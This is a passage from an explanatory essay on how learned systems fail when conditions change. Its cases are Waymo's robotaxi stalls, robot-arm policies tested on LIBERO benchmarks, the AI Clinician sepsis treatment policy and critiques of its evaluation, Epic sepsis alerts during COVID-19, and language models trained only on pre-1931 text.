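Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed that a blackout was unusual, saying "California loses power all the time." In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, both call for extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, and Cummings also wants companies to have backup remote staff. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, proposes that regulators require companies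 to join simulated emergencies.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that the industry manages its queues badly. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. Smith also argues that a car has not reached a safe state if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. This is a serious objection to relying on abstention, because a car that declines to drive, unlike a program that declines to answer a question, still occupies the road.

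Waymo had earlier warnings about stalled driverless cars. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials documented dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars in the months before August 2023, when the state approved Waymo's commercial service. Emergency crews warned at the time that stalled cars could delay them.

After the blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission both looked into it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covers a January hearing at which a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing emergency vehicles. The representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Without those figures, the public couldn't tell from the 7,000 successful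 crossings how often the handover had failed.

Waymo cars were part of further gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, after which Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

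In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, a separate problem from the blackout. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

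That same week, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several Waymo cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams, and the company suspended its service there again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A flood, like a blackout, can affect many cars at once, but information about power outages doesn't help a car cross a flooded street.

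## Robot arms trained on human demonstrations

Many robot arms now learn household and factory tasks by copying people. On a standard simulated test, the resulting policies often succeed more than 90 percent of the time. But in 2025 researchers found that many failed after a change as simple as moving the camera or a bottle. More varied data and practice have since fixed some of these failures.

### From human operator to robot policy

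To record a demonstration, a person operates the arm remotely while the robot logs its camera images, its joint positions and the commands it receives. Engineers then take a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further to predict the person's movements from the images, the joint positions and a written instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". The result is called a vision-language-action model.

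*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion parameters, including 860 million in the part that produces the movements. This part works much like the diffusion model that learned to drive.

Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a ten-second movement takes 500. A policy that chose each command separately would react 500 times to an arm that was slightly out of place, and each reaction could add an error. π0.7 predicts 50 commands at once, carries out 15 or 25 of them, then predicts again from new images. This method, called *action chunking*, reduces drift because the policy reacts less often. If it carries out 25 commands at a time, it reacts only 20 times in ten seconds.

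Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues' proof that chunking prevents exponential growth in error applies to systems that are stable when left alone. A robot arm roughly meets this condition because a simple controller pulls each joint toward its commanded position, but a cup slipping out of the gripper does not meet it. Chunking also makes the robot slower to react to changes, since by the end of a 25-command chunk it is acting on images that are half a second old.

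### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects have moved too little for a person to notice. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle new conditions.

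*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one condition at a time. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Camera moved | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37% | 7% | 50% |
| Instruction reworded | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Different lighting | 86% | 80% | 59% |
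| Different background | 92% | 79% | 80% |
| Noisy images | 77% | 79% | 25% |
| Objects added or moved | 77% | 70% | 34% |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced success rates the most overall. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped. OpenVLA-OFT has one, and the success rate of a version without it fell to 17 percent when the outside camera moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43 to 67 percent of the time.

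Changing two conditions at once hurts OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than one would expect from their separate effects. A real kitchen may differ from the training data in lighting, layout and camera position at the same time, so tests that change one condition at a time probably understate the problem.

Some changes might make a task impossible, so *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of 11 changes to a robot's hardware setup, checks that at least one model or specially informed controller can succeed under each condition.

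Tests like these can isolate a cause in a way that military history can't, because nobody can rerun May 1940 with the French Seventh Army at Reims and everything else the same.

### Do robots replay memorized movements?

Zhou and colleagues told a robot to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper reached for where the bottle usually stood. The robot made nearly the same movement even when the instruction was random letters.

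The camera image showed the empty spot on the table, a clear sign that the situation was new. But training had only rewarded the policy for predicting movements, and the bottle was there in every recording. French commanders also failed to act on signs of an attack through the Ardennes, but they had reasons for discounting the signs, and other officers could dispute those reasons.

In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) give average LIBERO-PRO results over four sets of tasks for newer models, including their own.

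| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Wu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object looks different | 28% | 86% | 85% |
| Instruction reworded | 59% | 95% | 95% |
| Object in a different place | 6% | 27% | 39% |
| Different task | 1% | 25% | 37% |

Wu and colleagues point out that a robot can handle a bottle of a different color or a reworded instruction by replaying a movement it memorized, because the required movement is the same. It needs a new movement when the bottle is somewhere else or the task is different, and in those tests even the robot model π0.5 succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues' model did better by first forming an internal plan, made of numbers instead of words, and using it for every chunk of movements.

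Replay can't be the whole explanation. Moving the camera doesn't change which movement is correct, so a robot that blindly replayed its movements would pass that test. Most models did badly on it, and their success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera. The policies seem to use the image to recognize a familiar scene and guide a familiar movement, and this stops working when the scene looks unfamiliar.

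Some models also ignored their instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on one set of tasks, and much worse only on long tasks. When Fei and colleagues changed the goal from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, models still tended to reach for the soup, and success fell nearly to zero. Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model can predict the movement from the scene alone and doesn't need the words. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier to detect with a test that replaces the instruction with one from another task, random words or nothing.

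A policy that makes little use of an instruction's meaning can still fail when the wording changes. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added distracting content to the instructions. Even in the mildest version, OpenVLA-OFT and another model, AVA-VLA, lost nearly all of their original success rate, while five other models kept 60 to 73 percent of theirs.

Newer models can sometimes follow instructions that contradict patterns in their training data. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of the demonstrations it was trained on. They also told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though they had only collected recordings of food being moved from a fridge to a microwave. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models on both tasks, but for the microwave task it needed a second model to generate images of what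 the scene should look like a few seconds later.

### What more data fixes

Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes and conditions. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68 to 80 percent. Success with a moved camera rose from 56 to 93 percent, but success from a new starting pose rose only from 22 to 30 percent. The same automated system generated the training runs and the test conditions, so these gains show that a policy can learn to handle changes somebody foresaw, but are much weaker evidence that it can handle unforeseen ones.

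The variety of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20 percent of its robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random 20 percent. The first did much worse on short tasks that neither had trained on. This fits Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiment, in which training on ten times as many hours of driving from one town made a policy drive worse in another.

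The quality of the demonstrations matters too. Behavior cloning doesn't filter out bad ones, but engineers can discard them or add labels that do some of the filtering. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry-folding recordings by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent and on all of them. Ordinary models could get worse as lower-quality recordings were added. Models that also received labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving, because engineers could then ask for fast, high-quality folding without mistakes.

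By October 2026 the best scores on LIBERO-Plus were much higher than a year earlier. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports scores of 87.8 percent overall and 96.2 percent from new starting poses, compared with 98.2 percent on unchanged tasks. Its model did not use the large-scale robot pretraining that several competitors rely on. New camera positions and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a model that scored 97 percent on LIBERO and 80 percent on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training.

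Other models still have severe weaknesses. One model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two percentage points when the lighting changed but fell to 9.8 percent when the camera moved.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models under 22 kinds of change, including blurred images, false position readings and delayed commands. The models' average success rates, normally between 79 and 97 percent, fell to between 40 and 63 percent. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success to about a third of its normal rate. Results under a mild change sometimes didn't predict results under a stronger one. One model, π0.5, kept 67 percent of its normal success under mild motion blur, 36 percent under medium blur and less than 1 percent under strong blur.

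### How SAILOR plans its own recoveries

Extra demonstrations mostly show what an expert does when things go well. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, wanted a robot to work out how to recover from its own mistakes without asking a person. Their system, SAILOR, starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations, then also learns from the robot's own attempts. It adds a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after an action, and a *reward model*, which scores how much a situation resembles those in the expert's demonstrations. It then acts in four steps:

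1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight movements.
2. A planner makes many small changes to this proposal and uses the world model to predict where each version would lead.
3. The reward model scores the predicted situations, and the planner searches further around the best versions.
4. The robot makes the first movement of the corrected plan, looks again and returns to step 1.

In 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or lifting a peg, SAILOR consistently did better than cloned policies trained on the same demonstrations. Jain and colleagues then gave the cloned policies five to ten times as many demonstrations. They improved at first but leveled off after about 100, and with 200 they still did worse than SAILOR.

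SAILOR could practice in the simulator, an advantage the cloned policies lacked. But practice alone doesn't explain its results, because a method that learned from practice without a world model did worse even with five times as many trials.

SAILOR mainly corrects drift. Its world model is accurate only in situations similar to those the expert or the robot has already encountered. If somebody replaced an object with a much heavier one, the world model's predictions could be wrong too, and the planner might choose a bad correction until the robot had practiced with the new object.

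### Human takeovers and robot practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained real robots through a mixture of practice and human correction. Their model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robots. For each new task, they first trained it on demonstrations of that task, then repeated three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people record whether each attempt succeeds. In some attempts, an expert takes over remotely to correct a mistake.
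2. A second network learns to predict how long the robot still needs to finish. The system labels an action good if it improves this forecast enough.
3. Engineers retrain the policy on all the attempts, with the labels as an extra input. The expert's corrections always count as good. Afterward, they set the label to "good" whenever the robot works.

The forecast helps identify where the robot went wrong. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot picks up an espresso machine's filter holder badly and later struggles to insert it. The robot needs to change its grasp, even though the failure comes at the insertion.

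Takeovers resemble DAgger, except that the expert takes control during the robot's attempt instead of labeling it afterward. Amin and colleagues don't think takeovers are enough by themselves, because they disrupt the attempt, experts aren't consistent, and the corrections do little to improve details such as speed.

The table compares the final policies with the same model before practice, when it had learned the task only from demonstrations.

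| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no takeovers | More than 90% success, 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with takeovers | Twice as many boxes per hour, about 90% success at folding and at labeling |
| Making espresso | Attempts alone and with takeovers | More than twice as many drinks per hour, about half as many failures |
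| Folding button-up shirts | Attempts alone and with takeovers | More than twice as many shirts per hour, about half as many failures |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no takeovers | 97% success |

In the collar test, Amin and colleagues laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. The robot learned to avoid this one mistake without any new demonstrations. A round of 600 attempts would have taken about 33 hours of robot time if each had lasted the full 200 seconds allowed. An army can't repeat the same attack on a real enemy 600 times and put everything back in place after each one.

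Practice on one task mainly prepares a robot for the conditions in which it practices, though π∗0.6 also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Before a robot can adapt to a change through practice, somebody has to notice the change, and the robot then needs time for new attempts. The time needed is getting shorter, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that uses a few hours of data to make robots faster at precise tasks.

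### Evidence that broad training generalizes

The best evidence comes from a robot that folded shirts even though the training data had no examples of that type of robot folding laundry. Ai and colleagues had recorded most of their folding demonstrations on a small two-armed robot, then used the model π0.7 to control two larger, heavier industrial arms. The model succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who knew how to fold shirts with other robots but had never tried it with this one, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time.

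π0.7 couldn't have done this by replaying the recorded movements. On the small robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited their shape and position better. It had seen the larger arms do other tasks, and it seems to have combined that experience with what it had learned about folding.

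π0.7 also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and did so much more reliably than the company's earlier models. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The LIBERO failures therefore don't show that copying people can produce only memorized movements. Those models had a final round of training on a narrow set of tasks and scenes, which may have encouraged memorization.

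It is hard to tell how new a task is for a model with so much training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a company post about the same model, describes a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had deliberately demonstrated. With only a general instruction, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and engineers later used those spoken instructions to train a second policy that could guide the robot without a person. Air fryers were not entirely new to the model, however. When the company searched the training data, it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and related examples in a public dataset, though the recorded movements looked quite different from what the robot did with the sweet potato.

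## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Researchers who want a computer to recommend treatments can't let a half-trained policy practice on patients the way a robot practices folding shirts, so they start from hospital records. These contain hundreds of thousands of decisions and, unlike most recordings of drivers, show how each case ended. The best-known attempt, a 2018 research prototype called the AI Clinician, used those outcomes to look for better treatments than the doctors had chosen. Hospitals used simpler software that warns staff of a dangerous infection, and in 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic changed the conditions it worked in.

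### Why outcomes in a record can mislead

Doctors act on things that records often omit, such as how a patient looks and breathes. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail. Doctors can tell at the bedside that 200 of them are gravely ill, but the records don't show this. A drug lowers the risk of death for both the gravely ill and the other 800, and doctors give it mostly to the gravely ill.

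| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 64 of 160 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Less ill | 4 of 80 (5%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| All, as they appear in the record | 68 of 240 (28%) | 96 of 760 (13%) |

A computer has only the bottom row, where the drug seems to double the risk of death. A policy that scored treatments by past outcomes would therefore withhold it from everyone. A cloned policy that always picks the most common action would do the same, because doctors withheld the drug from 76 percent of patients. Under either policy, 200 patients would die, compared with 164 under the doctors and 120 if everyone got the drug.

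Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can show whether a record includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, so researchers have to ask doctors what is missing.

Hospital records also can't show what an untried treatment would have done. When Gottesman and colleagues trained policies on sepsis records, the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried on them, looked better than treatments with known bad results.

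Some of what doctors know does enter the record indirectly. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a study in which the time of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result for up to 86 percent of lab tests. A doctor who orders a blood test at 3 a.m. is probably worried. A model that relies on such orders has the same weakness as the car that learned to brake when its dashboard light came on (causal confusion), and its risk scores can rise once a hospital orders the test routinely, even if patients are no sicker.

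### How the AI Clinician learned

Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can harm a patient, and doctors' choices vary widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy to choose both doses every four hours. They used records of 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston hospital, with 48 variables for each patient, such as age, blood pressure and lab results.

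1. They sorted the patients' four-hour periods into 750 states, each containing periods with similar measurements.
2. They divided the dose of each treatment into five levels, one of them zero, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. For each state and action, they counted which states the patients reached next. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
4. They set a reward of 100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died, then calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward. Each step of delay reduced the reward by 1 percent.

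This policy comes from reinforcement learning on a fixed record, so it never tried a treatment itself. Unlike behavior cloning, it selects the treatments with the best estimated results, even when doctors more often gave others. But it still depends on doctors' past decisions, because it can choose only among treatments they gave fairly often.

The records don't include doctors' reasons, which caused a problem even before training. When doctors judge a case hopeless, they may stop the vasopressors, and the patient dies soon afterward. A learning algorithm could count this as a failed attempt to save the patient. Komorowski and colleagues therefore removed patients who fitted this pattern, but they had to infer the doctors' intentions from the timing of the last dose and the death.

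To estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy, they gave more weight to patients whose doctors had happened to act as the policy would have. This method is *importance sampling*. In its basic form, a patient with $T$ treatment decisions has the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action the doctors took in state $s_t$. If the policy allows only one action in each state, a single disagreement makes the whole product zero. Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the test, so that it took its preferred action 99 percent of the time and some other action 1 percent of the time. A patient whose doctors disagreed with it then still counted, though usually for very little.

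Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy, chose the one with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. On a scale from −100 to 100, the doctors' treatment scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician scored 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the patients' actual treatment, and it recommended less fluid on average. Patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate. The researchers concluded that its choices were on average reliably better than the doctors', but that it needed testing in clinical trials.

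### What the scores were based on

Gottesman and colleagues had described the weaknesses of such tests months before the AI Clinician appeared. Their group included Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team. They built a similar policy from the same Boston database and then examined the evaluation methods.

The test data covered 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero. The average stay was 13 four-hour periods, and if doctors agree with a policy half the time, the chance that they agree in all 13 is 1 in 8,192. Those 25 patients had stayed for only 3.7 periods on average, so they were not typical. Under one version of importance sampling, never giving either treatment seemed to work best, because the only patients who counted were those healthy enough to need neither.

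Comparing death rates by dose was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the death rate against the gap between the actual and recommended doses, and got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point where the two matched. They got similar curves when the recommended doses were random or zero. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the gap mainly reflected how sick the patient was.

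The learned policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies matched the original one on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

These numbers come from their own policies, and the AI Clinician's softened test could draw on more patients. But their formula for converting scores into death rates also gives reason to doubt the AI Clinician's result. If a share $m$ of patients die, the score is roughly $100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step and $T$ is the number of steps in a stay. The AI Clinician used a $\gamma$ of 0.99, and an average stay in the Boston data lasted 14.4 steps. With these values, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17 percent, close to the 16.4 percent recorded in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's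 84.5 corresponds to about 1 percent. It is hard to believe that better doses of two treatments could prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis. Shorter stays would imply a higher death rate, but the score would then describe patients with unusually short stays rather than typical patients.

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter et al., 2019) examines treatment recommendations for individual patients. Jeter et al. objected that a learned policy could give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. They also objected that, in most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors.

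Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that Jeter's group had trained a different model on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They agreed that the no-drug score was misleading because it came from the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician could not have the same bias because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They defended early vasopressors as a reasonable treatment, citing a randomized trial in which early use helped control shock. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for clinical use.

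The reply answers the charge that the AI Clinician tended to recommend doing nothing, but it doesn't show that the patients who counted most in the policy's score were typical. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. That supports their claim that the policy avoids treatments nobody uses, but it also means that in nearly a third of states, at most one decision in 20 matched the recommendation. They also conceded that their dose comparison was flawed, because it counted a patient who received a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little as having received the recommended amount.

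Estimates of a policy's performance based on past records can be badly wrong. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learner. The learned policy looked good when they evaluated it from the records but performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator, a check that no hospital database allows.

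### Safety checks and tests with doctors

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the AI Clinician's developers tested how often it would make any of four obviously hazardous decisions, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid. Doctors had made one of the four in 21,489 of 984,269 recorded periods. The original AI Clinician would have done so in 20,079, and a version retrained with a penalty for these decisions in 18,929, 12 percent fewer than the doctors.

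The doctors weren't necessarily wrong in all those cases. When blood pressure was very low, they gave little or no treatment more than half the time, mostly to patients who were otherwise less ill. They may have had good reasons that nobody recorded.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a newer system on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis. Overall, its recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions when compared by importance sampling. That average can be misleading, because the advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems and among patients who could reasonably have been treated in widely different ways. Severity of illness alone did not remove the advantage.

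Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six difficult written cases to 228 critical care physicians, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Physicians without AI advice chose a top-rated treatment 47 percent of the time. Those who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56 percent of the time, though always following the recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment only 32 percent of the time. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a better treatment close to it. The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the study used expert ratings instead of patient outcomes. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues still considered it unclear whether such systems improve decisions in practice.

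### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model does less than the AI Clinician. It calculates a risk score from a patient's record and alerts staff when the score is high, and the staff decide what to do. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, makes the model, and more than half of US hospitals use it, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

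In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients now had a fever caused by a virus.

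Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined up the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
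| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35 percent and the number of alerts rose by 43 percent. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so many healthier patients were no longer there. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9 to 14 percent. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

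Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues didn't test whether alerts were correct. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. But even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

### How much the alert depended on clinicians

The first version of Epic's sepsis model learned in part to predict what clinicians would do, unlike a model that only predicts sepsis from temperature and blood pressure. This was because its developer had defined sepsis by the treatment and care patients received, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). When Michigan researchers used standard diagnostic criteria instead, the model caught only a third of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

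In a later Michigan study of 77,000 hospitalized adults, researchers tested how well the model could identify sepsis that clinicians didn't already suspect. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without; guessing at random would score 50 percent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports 62 percent for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) adds that such data may arrive too late to help clinicians start treatment sooner. Epic replied that other hospitals had published evidence of benefits to patients.

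The second version depends much less on clinicians. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it at four sites, where it scored 82 to 92 percent on the same measure. The scores fell only to between 80 and 90 percent when researchers judged it against the moment clinicians first suspected sepsis. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that moment, depending on the site.

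Even an accurate sepsis alert can often interrupt staff with false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 3.3 percent of hospitalizations involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 hospitalizations, the model would flag about 20 of the 33 with sepsis and 120 of the 967 without it, or about six false alerts for every true one.

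It is also hard to show that alerts save lives. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another system, TREWS, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on quickly, so part of the difference may come from their choice of patients, as with the drug in the table of 1,000 patients.

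### Who noticed, and how hospitals can monitor models

Changes within a hospital can also make a model stop working. Finlayson and colleagues describe one that predicted deaths in intensive care until the hospital switched to new record-keeping software, which stored the same measurements slightly differently.

| Problem | Who noticed | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations made bad treatment policies look good | Gottesman and colleagues | Random doses and no treatment produced similar curves |
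| Sepsis alerts multiplied in 2020 | Nurses in Michigan | Too many alerts during their work |
| The alert relied on clinicians' suspicions | Michigan researchers | Accuracy fell when they counted only early predictions |
| New software disabled a model | Researchers | Accuracy dropped suddenly at the changeover |

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a committee like Michigan's, with both clinical and technical members, and make it easy for staff to report odd results. Before using a model somewhere new, the hospital should run it silently and compare its output with what happens to patients. Once the model is in use, the committee should monitor its inputs, outputs and accuracy, and retrain it or switch it off when necessary. These recommendations don't show how many hospitals follow them.

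Counting alerts is the easiest of these checks. In Wong and colleagues' data, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9 or 10 percent for nine weeks, then reached 15 percent in the second week after the first COVID-19 case. An automatic count could have prompted a review at least a week before Michigan switched its alerts off, though it couldn't have shown whether the alerts were wrong. Checking accuracy takes longer because someone has to determine which patients had sepsis. A helpful alert may also be counted as false if it leads to early treatment that keeps the patient from developing sepsis.

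Slow changes are easier to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than among 100 patients from the original period. The researchers also added 1,500 recent patients to newer training data without labelling which of them had sepsis, but the number of missed cases stayed about the same.

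A hospital can switch off an alert much faster than an army can replace its doctrine. Michigan's staff could still recognize sepsis without the software, whereas French officers in May 1940 had not been trained to fight any other way. But staff can lose such skills if they come to depend on a model. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms became worse at detecting disease.

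## Language models trained only on old text

A language model first learns much like a cloned driving policy, except that the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. Most models learn from fairly recent text, which leaves little later history to test them on. Several groups have therefore trained models only on text from before a much earlier date, so that they can give a model information about later events and measure how well it handles them.

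Language models trained only on old text give researchers a cleaner experiment than any war or blackout, because researchers know roughly where the training record stops and exactly what came after it. If they only measure how a model rates text that people wrote, they also rule out drift caused by the model's own actions, since it takes none.

### Building a model that stops in 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. Works from before that date are out of copyright in the United States. The collection contains 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

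All of this text came from paper. Conventional scanning software makes so many mistakes that, with the same computing power, models trained on its output reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the output with simple rules raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

A model that can only continue a text needs training to answer questions, but modern example conversations would teach it modern ideas. So Levine and colleagues made examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade Talkie's answers and trained Talkie to score higher, which they acknowledge makes it less authentic. After this stage, a smaller early version wrote in the list format of web articles.

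*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach for TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Each of the model's example answers could use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

### How later text leaks in

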